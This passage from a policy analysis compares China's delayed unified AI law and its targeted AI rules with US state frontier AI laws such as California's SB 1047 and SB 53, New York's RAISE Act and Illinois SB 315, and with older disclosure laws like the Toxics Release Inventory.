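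Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) published the rival proposal on 16 March 2024. Seven law schools drafted it, according to Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024). It does more to promote the industry, for example by allowing developers to train models on copyrighted works under certain conditions. Its strictest rules apply to "critical AI", which covers systems used in critical infrastructure, systems that seriously affect people's lives or freedom, and general-purpose models above certain thresholds for computing power, parameters or use.

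The proposal leaves that level for regulators to set. Regulators could also revise the negative list without a new law. Either approach would have been easier to keep up to date than the fixed threshold in California's SB 53, but would also have let regulators exempt most models without a vote.

### Why officials have held back

Wang Hongyu gave the fullest official explanation in a July 2024 speech, which Geopolitechs recorded and summarized. Wang directs the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which helps draft and examine bills. He accepted that AI carries risks but warned against exaggerating them, saying that too much emphasis on safety could stall the technology and make China lose its competitive advantage. His guiding principle was 不发展就是最大的不安全, "failing to develop is the greatest insecurity".

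Wang compared the approaches of China, the United States and the EU, and spoke repeatedly of "major power competition". He also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road and is often blamed for holding back the British car industry. His remarks are good evidence that legislators worried about burdening Chinese companies. It is less clear that they were mainly concerned about the United States, because Wang's argument would apply to any competitor.

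The same speech is the best evidence that officials preferred narrow rules. Wang wanted to begin by interpreting existing laws flexibly, for instance on the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council would then write rules for particular uses, as they had for self-driving cars. The legislature would handle urgent problems through short laws or amendments, an approach officials call 小快灵, "small, fast and nimble". A general AI law would cover only the basic questions common to all uses.

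Events since then have largely followed that order. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, and ministries have kept writing their own rules. In May 2026 Wu praised "small, fast and nimble" lawmaking as a way to respond quickly, at a press conference where comprehensive legislation was also promised. Officials may see the two as complementary, with a broad law coming after they have learned from the narrow rules what works.

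Another common explanation is that the government put growth first after DeepSeek's success. In January 2025 the Chinese developer released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower reported cost. The State Council dropped the AI law from its legislative plan four months later. In August it published a policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, that pushes almost every industry to adopt AI over the following decade. DeepSeek had also done well under the existing rules, which gave officials less reason to change them.

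But DeepSeek cannot be the reason the Standing Committee left an AI law off its five-year plan in 2023, or the reason Wang was already arguing for caution in 2024. It may have strengthened a preference that officials already had. The main evidence that it did more is the timing, and the May 2025 plan gives no reason for dropping the law.

Officials have also pointed to the difficulty of the subject. In March 2026 Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and had to balance regulation with protection. Akin Gump likewise attributed the uncertain timetable in 2024 to the complexity of the legal issues. Wang listed copyright, liability for harm, data protection and ethics among them. Different uses of AI need different answers to these questions, which makes it hard to write a single law that is specific enough to be useful.

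Rapid change in AI helps to explain why China has relied on measures issued by regulators instead of a unified law. Regulators issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in 2023 despite uncertainty about the technology, and they can correct those measures without going to the legislature.

Rivalry between government agencies is the explanation with the weakest evidence. It is plausible because the Cyberspace Administration, the science and industry ministries and the main planning agency all have a stake in AI, and a general law would have to decide which of them leads. The AI office proposed in the model law would have forced that decision. Under the State Council's 2025 plan, ministries must consult each other on bills that affect their powers, and the Ministry of Justice must refer serious disagreements to a higher level. Those instructions apply to every bill, so they show that such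 disputes are common but not that one has held up an AI law.

### Who still wants a law

Delegates to the National People's Congress (NPC) keep asking for a unified AI law. At the 2025 session they submitted five bills calling for an AI law, each of which needed the support of at least 30 delegates or a whole delegation. The Standing Committee's March 2026 report listed an AI law among the subjects its plans already covered. The legislature's committees have revealed little in their replies, and Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful update on the AI law in the latest ones.

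Some of the pressure for stronger AI rules comes from people close to industry. Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology, wrote in the Party newspaper People's Daily in March 2026 that China needed stronger legal and ethical frameworks for AI, according to aisafetychina. He also proposed a system for AI emergencies, with regular drills involving several ministries. Zong Qiang, an NPC delegate from the state-owned operator China Telecom, warned that AI-written malicious code and voice deepfakes were making fraud much more effective, and proposed dedicated legislation. Neither called for a frontier AI law like California's.

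The Party leadership has moved in the same direction, though in general terms. Its October 2025 recommendations for the Five-Year Plan called for better AI laws, regulations and policies (Cao, 2026). In March 2026, Justice Minister He Rong promised to speed up research on AI legislation (Xinhua, *Minister*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice reviews bills for the State Council and can organize the drafting itself when the leadership considers a bill urgent. Its growing role may therefore help settle disagreements between ministries, if those have been part of the reason for the delay.

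### Abandoned, or merely slow?

China often takes many years to pass a major law on digital technology. Scholars wrote a draft personal information law for the government in the mid-2000s, but the legislature did not pass one until 2021. Most of that time passed before September 2018, when the Standing Committee made the law a priority by putting it in Category I of its five-year plan, along with a data security law. It passed both within three years. The table compares the AI law with these two laws and three others.

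| Law | Step that put it on the agenda | First review | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Law | Drafting group formed, December 2013 | December 2016 | August 2018 |
| Data Security Law | Category I, September 2018 | June 2020 | June 2021 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Category I, September 2018 | October 2020 | August 2021 |
| National Development Planning Law | Category I, September 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
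| Private Economy Promotion Law | Standing Committee's 2024 plan | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| AI law | State Council's preparatory list, June 2023 | Not scheduled in the 2026 plan | Not passed |

More than three years after it was first listed, the AI law has no date for a first review, so it is moving more slowly than the two data laws did. But those laws had a firm place in the Standing Committee's five-year plan, which the AI law has never had, so it would be fairer to compare the AI law with other projects in the preparatory group.

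The Standing Committee named 22 new laws and revisions in the preparatory group in 2024. By April 2026, it or the full Congress had passed six of them, including laws on national parks and development planning. Another eight were under review or scheduled for a first review that year, and the remaining eight were still in the preparatory group. A law that starts there thus has a good chance of advancing within two years, but AI legislation has not advanced. A comprehensive finance law, listed with AI as a subject for study in 2024, was on the schedule for first review by 2025, although the committee had to schedule it again in 2026.

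A law can also stay in the preparatory group for a very long time. Officials began work on a telecommunications law in the 1980s, and it was still in that group in the 2026 plan. The State Council has regulated the industry under its own regulation since 2000. This is the most discouraging precedent for an AI law, because it shows that the government can govern an important industry for decades without a statute if lower-ranking rules meet its needs.

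China seems to have postponed a unified AI law rather than abandoned it. Officials have kept AI legislation on every yearly plan since 2023, and the State Council gave it more emphasis in 2026 than in 2025. But the government has not yet treated the law as a priority. Judging by the private business law, it could probably pass one quickly if it did. In 2024, Geopolitechs predicted at least two or three more years without an AI law. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan schedules no first review, so even three years now looks too short.

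The current Standing Committee's term ends in March 2028. If the State Council submitted a draft in 2027, the committee could just about finish it, since recent laws have often needed three reviews over about a year. Otherwise, the clearest sign of the leadership's intentions would be the next five-year legislative plan, probably due in September 2028. If that plan placed an AI law in Category I and the law moved at the pace of the two data laws, it would pass in about 2031.

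## How stable are the targeted rules that China uses instead?

China has not yet passed a unified AI law and governs AI mainly through narrow rules that ministries write for one kind of service or activity at a time. Regulators have issued six such rules since the end of 2021. They appear never to have repealed one or reduced its duties after it took effect. Regulators have softened rules earlier, between the published draft and the final text.

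### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It also commits the state to support the use of AI in cybersecurity. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presented Article 20 as part of a turn toward sector-specific regulation.

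The article, as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, has the state as the subject of every sentence. It gives developers no duties, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. Legislators also added it late. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a first draft of the amendment in September 2022. Some committee members, local governments and members of the public asked for a response to AI after the first review of the 2025 bill. A legislative committee proposed the article's text on 24 October, four days before the vote.

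Putting AI into a statute still matters because only the legislature can amend or delete the article, and ministries can cite it as a basis for new rules. Under Chinese law, a ministry may not impose new duties on companies by departmental rule without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cite the Cybersecurity Law as one such basis. A future rule on safety testing could cite Article 20, but so could a rule promoting the industry.

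The higher fines matter more to companies. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from 100,000 yuan (about $14,300) to 2 million, and the maximum for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). An operator that fails to stop or remove prohibited content can also be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. Because the Interim Measures leave most penalties to statutes, the amendment raised the penalties for breaking them without changing their text. A new Article 73 confirms that officials can reduce or waive penalties where China's general law on administrative penalties allows it.

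### One rule for each kind of service

The oldest of the six rules, on algorithm recommendation, took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers the systems that choose what people see in video feeds and shopping apps, and requires companies to let users turn off personalized recommendations. The deep synthesis rule took effect on 10 January 2023. It covers deepfakes, cloned voices and other synthetic media, and requires providers to label such content and verify users' identities. The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect seven months later.

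All three still apply, and newer rules supplement rather than replace them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators appear not to have changed the wording of any of the three. The word "interim" in the title of the 2023 measures is little sign that they will be replaced soon, since China's "interim" regulations on value-added tax lasted from 1993 until a statute replaced them in January 2026.

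When regulators want more from companies, they write another rule. The measures on labeling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, made the labeling duty in the deep synthesis rule stricter and much more specific without changing that rule itself. Providers must add visible labels to content that could mislead people and put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for these labels. A mandatory national standard sets the format.

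China issued two more rules in the spring of 2026. Measures issued on 20 March require organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. Some projects that affect people's behavior, emotions or health also need a further review by experts. On 10 April five agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, which apply to AI companions and took effect on 15 July.

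The companion rules narrowed before they took effect. The December 2025 draft did not make clear whether they would cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final text covers only services that offer continuing emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. The duties on the services it covers are strict. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, must step in when a user seems suicidal, and must file a safety assessment before launch and again at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

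China's rules can have considerable practical force even where the penalties look weak. Fines under the companion rules stop at 200,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large company, yet the largest companies gave up products. Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent removed user-built companion bots from its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to remove theirs on 15 July. Shanghai's internet regulator says it removed more than 14,000 such bots in a separate campaign. The companies were probably less worried about fines than about the regulators' power to shut a service down. App stores must also refuse to list a companion app that has not completed its assessment.

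### What changed between April and July 2023

The Interim Measures on generative AI show most clearly which duties Chinese regulators will give up. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 11 April 2023, just over four months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final text followed in July. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
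| Who is covered | Anyone developing or using generative AI to serve the public | The same, but with an express exemption for companies and institutes that do not serve the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
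| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such duty in these measures |
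| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | None of their own; other laws apply |

Lawyers immediately noticed that the final measures were looser than the draft. Morrison Foerster's *China* contrasted the draft's "extensive restrictions" with a more balanced final text, and Conventus Law found the final measures narrower, with fewer obligations for providers.

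No developer could have met the draft's duty to guarantee true output, because language models make things up, and the three-month deadline for retraining would have been hard to keep for every kind of prohibited answer. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers in China, wrote that the regulators revised the draft substantially in response to public feedback. The Party leadership's priorities were also shifting. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence as well as to its risks. The bodies that signed the final text with the Cyberspace Administration included the main planning agency and the science and industry ministries, which are all expected to deliver growth. The final measures give "equal importance to development and security", a phrase that Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases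 "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) singled out. The regulators did not explain each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these pressures mattered.

The regulators kept the main political requirements. Providers remained responsible for what their systems produce, and the final text still requires respect for "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of the state. Most of the duties the regulators loosened would have cost companies a lot while adding little to the control of public opinion.

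Some of the loosening was also limited or later partly reversed. These measures dropped their identity check, but the deep synthesis rule still required one. The duty to protect adults from over-reliance, cut in 2023, returned in 2026 for AI companions. Companion providers must now remind any user who shows signs of dependence that the companion is an AI, and must display a notice after every two hours of continuous use.

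### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The draft would add 14 banned and 26 restricted technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

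The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for uses such as national defense and critical infrastructure. Models with certain world-leading capabilities could need a license, as could models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed that size, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026).

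The proposed controls on AI exports have wide exemptions. Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, although the consultation ran until 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. The previous revision of the catalogue took a little over six months from draft to final text. At that pace, the new one would be final in late April 2027.

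Unlike its domestic AI rules, China's export-control catalogue has been both tightened and loosened. China first added AI technologies to it in August 2020. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* shows that a December 2022 draft proposed relaxing those entries, for example by limiting one on AI interfaces to Chinese and minority languages. The July 2025 revision added one technology and removed three, according to the state's international broadcaster, CGTN (2025).

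The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) can withdraw controls on goods even faster when it imposes them by simple announcement. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and in November it suspended them for a year after a trade truce with Washington. MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), which suspended part of an earlier control on exports to the United States, is one sentence long. A license requirement for large models would be just as easy to use in trade negotiations, so the export controls look like the least stable of China's AI rules.

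### Why the rules accumulate

The table summarizes the record up to early December 2026.

| Rule | In force | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation | 1 March 2022 | No known amendment |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | No known amendment; the 2025 measures made its labeling duty stricter |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Softened in draft; no known amendment; higher statutory fines since January 2026 |
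| Content labeling | 1 September 2025 | No known amendment |
| AI ethics review | Issued 20 March 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Scope narrowed in draft; too recent to judge |
| Export catalogue, AI entries | First entries in August 2020 | Relaxation proposed in 2022, large expansion proposed in 2026 |

China has not often reversed these rules, even though ministries could rewrite any of them within months and few bodies can block a change. The likeliest reason is that the rules serve aims the Party has held for decades, above all control over what the public reads and sees. The same party has ruled since 1949, so no new government arrives with a mandate to undo its predecessor's work, as Trump did with Biden's order. The rules are also narrow, so when a new product raises a new worry, regulators can write a rule for it and leave the old ones alone.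 In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes the 2026 additions as filling gaps that the earlier rules had left on ethics, AI agents and emotional chatbots.

The record is short, however. The oldest rule is not yet five years old, and AI has been a political priority throughout. The same regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has also loosened a binding rule on data transfers. It began requiring security assessments for many transfers abroad in September 2022, then exempted a large share of them in March 2024 after complaints from businesses and amid weak foreign investment. Another agency published strict draft rules for online games in December 2023 and took them off its website a month later, after the share prices of Tencent and NetEase fell sharply.

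These cases suggest that a duty's purpose predicts its survival better than its legal rank does. Duties that protect political control or children have lasted or come back in a new rule, while those that mainly burden business have been open to negotiation, usually before they took effect and occasionally afterwards.

### Catastrophic risk

None of the six rules appears to require developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. China's commitments on such dangers are mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. It lists the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control among the risks to manage. A second version, published a year later, paid more attention to loss of control. In December 2024,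 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance that cover safety testing and research into frontier risks.

These commitments have also accumulated, and the authorities have strengthened the framework. But they have not been tested as the 2023 draft was, because companies choose how much to spend on complying with them. A binding duty to evaluate frontier models would fall on the developers that the state most wants to succeed, and it would not help the state control public opinion. Judging by 2023, ministries would probably dilute such a duty. The framework also has no penalties or inspections, so a company could ignore it for years without any outsider noticing.

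Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, because here catastrophic risk overlaps with the Party's older concern for state security. AsiaOne reported that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. The commerce ministry justified the October draft partly by the danger of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, and said it wanted to keep AI "under human control". But the draft would cover only exports. A company could train a 3-trillion-parameter model and release it to the Chinese public without any duty under the catalogue. Rules on domestic release would have to come from the Cyberspace Administration or the legislature, and either could now build on Article 20.

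China also has two commitments to the United States. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Either government could leave the dialogue or stop using the channel without a vote. In July 2024 China suspended talks with Washington on nuclear arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

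## Do light transparency laws last longer than strict ones?

Chinese regulators dropped the most expensive requirements from their generative AI rules before publishing the final text. American state legislators have done much the same with rules on frontier models. The laws that passed mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, and none stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. Many supporters see this as a strength, arguing that a law that costs companies little provokes less resistance, so it passes more easily and survives longer.

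There is fairly good evidence that light transparency laws pass more easily than strict ones. Far less is known about how long they last, because the oldest such law on frontier AI, California's SB 53, has been in force for only 11 months.

### Why some reforms outlast others

Political scientists call it "policy feedback" when a law changes the politics that later decide whether it survives. In the standard example, Social Security pensions turned retired Americans into a large group of voters who defend the program.

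Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) applies the idea to regulation and other reforms, following major US reforms after their enactment. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, they rebuilt their route networks, new low-cost carriers entered the market and some of the old ones failed, so within a few years hardly anyone powerful wanted the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which also had broad bipartisan support, removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. But it created no comparable group with a stake in keeping the bargain, and Congress soon began adding new breaks and raising rates. Patashnik argues that a reform's survival depends less on the size of the original majority than on whether companies invest in the new arrangement and whether the old alliances break up.

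Frontier AI laws could help keep themselves in place. Companies that have paid for compliance staff and reporting systems may want their rivals to bear the same costs. Auditors, researchers and state officials who use the reports may defend the requirement to produce them. Companies can also get used to publishing safety frameworks and find it awkward to stop.

But policy feedback theory also gives a reason to doubt that the lightest laws last longest. A duty that matches what companies already do leads to little new spending and gives few people a new reason to defend the law. The theory favors a law that is mild enough to pass but demanding enough to give new groups a stake in keeping it.

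### What California gave up after the veto

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was a strict bill. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill.

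Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations, according to Pillsbury (2024). The bill covered newly trained models only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for those models would have been more than $10 million for a first violation and more than $30 million for later ones. The cost threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models was $10 million.

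Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), critics objected mainly to liability for harm, the effect of the shutdown rule on open-source models, and the monitoring of cloud customers.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security". Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so the threshold can't have been the decisive problem. The duties had changed, and a report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto had recommended transparency.

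SB 53 became lighter as it moved through the legislature. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025, but the final text dropped it, according to CSIS. Legislators also dropped a clause on how the state could extend the law to smaller developers. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The final text is stricter in one respect, because it counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, down from 100 in earlier drafts.

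### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul responded with a near-copy of SB 53, and at first neither side would compromise, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors eventually won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee the law. They also secured a requirement that developers explain how they "handle" risks, where Hochul's text had only required them to explain how they "approach" them.

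In return, the sponsors gave up the ban on unsafe releases and a test based on spending on computing power, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue and some Chinese developers. The maximum fines fell by 90%, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, IAPP notes.

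Accounts differ on when New York lost its audit requirement. Cooley says the March 2026 amendment removed it. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says legislators had removed it in an earlier amendment, and Phillips-Robins and Singer found no such requirement when they reviewed the bill a few weeks after it passed. The earlier date seems more likely, which would mean legislators dropped the audits before the governor began to bargain.

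Illinois legislators kept audits in their AI bill. One critic complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from acting as an auditor. Legislators then specified who could do the audits and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, partly at the request of Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The Illinois General Assembly's text bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. The bill passed the House 110-0 and the Senate 52-5, Akerman reports.

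The table compares the five texts.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Penalties tied to actual harm | Yes | No | No | No | No |
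| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Probably not | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
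| Industry's position | OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed | Anthropic supported | Tech and venture capital lobbied to weaken it | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the deal | OpenAI and Anthropic supported; trade groups opposed |

The bans, the shutdown rule and the duties on cloud companies disappeared and have not returned in any enacted state law. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", becoming the benchmark that later bills moved toward. Illinois fits that pattern only in part, because it started from California's text but added a duty that California had rejected.

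### Did resistance really fall?

OpenAI's change of position is the best evidence that it did. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the Illinois bill in 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

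One explanation is policy feedback. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both set up the reporting that SB 53 requires, so a similar law in Illinois would require little extra work from them and would expose rivals with thinner safety plans. Another is that the companies hoped for a single federal law and found matching state laws a tolerable substitute. A third is that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous, which made it harder to oppose a modest safety bill. The timing is consistent with all three.

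The rest of the industry continued to resist. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that no certified auditors or accepted methods exist for checking frontier models, so companies would face fines of up to $3 million for failing to do something impossible. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies have until 2028 and that the audit is modest, because it checks a developer only against its own published plan. NetChoice has a point about the lack of standards, but the audit requirement may create the demand that leads to their development.

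Light laws have also drawn political attacks. SB 53 followed a years-long lobbying battle and became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic. In November 2025 the industry super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, as its first target. Light laws can even attract preemption, because Congress can easily copy a reporting duty into federal law and then bar states from legislating on the subject, as the FRONTIER Act would have done.

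### Is strictness the right variable?

Skeptics of the claim point out that it rests on a tiny sample of one vetoed bill and three state laws. Two of those laws have not yet begun to impose duties, and passing a law does not show that it will last.

Defenders of light laws reply that lighter rules have fared better in other cases too. CSIS compared six state bills and found that the most demanding had failed while the moderate ones had become law. Colorado repealed its stricter AI act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules but left its frontier model duties unchanged.

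The Colorado and EU cases are weaker evidence than they seem that light laws last longer. The rules in both cases covered everyday uses of AI, so they burdened far more companies than the EU's duties for the most powerful models do. Those duties are stricter than SB 53 because they require companies to reduce the risks they find as well as disclose them, yet the Omnibus left them almost unchanged. The number of companies a rule burdens may predict its survival better than the size of the burden on each one.

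If so, SB 1047's strictness did not make its failure inevitable. The bill would have covered few developers directly, but its shutdown and cloud provisions also alarmed start-ups, open-source developers and computing companies. A future bill could ban unsafe releases by the largest developers without affecting anyone else. New York's original bill was close to this, and it passed both houses before the governor cut it back. Narrow scope therefore helps a strict bill but doesn't guarantee its success.

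### Do light duties survive only because they change little?

CSIS found that the successful bills mirrored what the industry was already doing. On this view, SB 53 has drawn no lawsuit because it requires little that large developers weren't already doing. Its survival so far would then show only that laws like this go unchallenged.

Supporters of SB 53 reply that it changed more than its critics acknowledge. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer found that companies were inconsistent about when and whether they published safety information on new models, and that no law required them to. They also found that no major developer published risk assessments of models it used only internally. SB 53 now requires large developers to send the state government summaries of those assessments. Companies can also be fined for breaking their own published frameworks, when previously they risked only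 embarrassment.

The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room for experiment and building rules around demonstrated risks. Brookings describes it as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. Both arguments depend on someone using the information. Incident reports are confidential, and the state won't publish its first anonymized summaries until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the law is producing useful evidence. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from the R Street Institute, another free-market group, objects even to this law, warning that the published reports could expose trade secrets and that compliance could be expensive.

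### The gap that stricter bills aim to fill

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still release a model it knows to be dangerous, if its framework allows the release. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, made a similar point about audits. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world."

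After the security incidents of 2026, that gap became a reason to reconsider the rules. New York legislators want minimum standards for frameworks, and the bills introduced in Congress in December would let a federal regulator block a model. Light laws may therefore face a fairly low risk of repeal but a much higher risk of being replaced by stricter ones.

Advocates of starting with light rules do not see this as a defect. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bores described SB 53 as "merely a first step" and accused some in the industry of treating it as the upper limit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as evidence of a broader shift from transparency to verification.

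The advocates' opponents fear that a first law can also weaken political support for a stronger one. Legislators can point to the existing law, and companies can say that they already comply. Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on events. Without Mythos and the summer's incidents, Illinois might still have passed its audit requirement, but Congress would probably not be discussing bills that let the government block a release.

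### What happened to older disclosure laws

Other industries have been subject to disclosure laws for decades. The closest model for SB 53 is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but sets no limit on the amount.

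The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nearly doubled the inventory's list of chemicals in 1994 and extended the reporting duty to power plants and mines in 1997. In 2006, under President George W. Bush, the agency let companies report many more chemicals on a shorter form that omits the quantities released. Most of the more than 100,000 public comments had opposed the change, and Congress reversed it in a spending bill in 2009. By then environmental groups, local newspapers and state governments had used the data for 20 years and were ready to defend it. This is policy feedback of the kind Patashnik describes, and it came more from the people who used the reports than from the companies that filed them.

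Practical results are harder to judge. The duty to report remained in force, and reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half in about a decade. But Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton later compared companies' reports with air monitor readings and found that, for some chemicals, the reported declines were larger than the measured ones.

Congress has kept the light duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 but exempted many companies from the strict one. The act, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, required listed companies to assess their own financial controls and to have an outside auditor check the assessment. The vote was 423-3 in the House and 99-0 in the Senate. The audits cost far more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had predicted, and small companies complained. The SEC postponed their audits several times, and in 2010 Congress exempted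 them permanently. In 2012 it also exempted many newly listed companies from the audits for up to five years.

That pattern supports the claim that light laws last longer, but only for small companies. Large companies still undergo the audits more than 20 years later. Accounting firms earn substantial fees from the audits, and investors expect them. Developers subject to the Illinois audit have more than $500 million in revenue, so they resemble the large companies that are still audited.

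Several other disclosure laws have lasted badly. The table sets them beside the two success stories.

| Law | What companies must disclose | How officials weakened it | How officials strengthened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | Yearly releases of listed chemicals | Shorter form for many chemicals, 2006; reversed in 2009 | More chemicals in 1994, more industries in 1997 |
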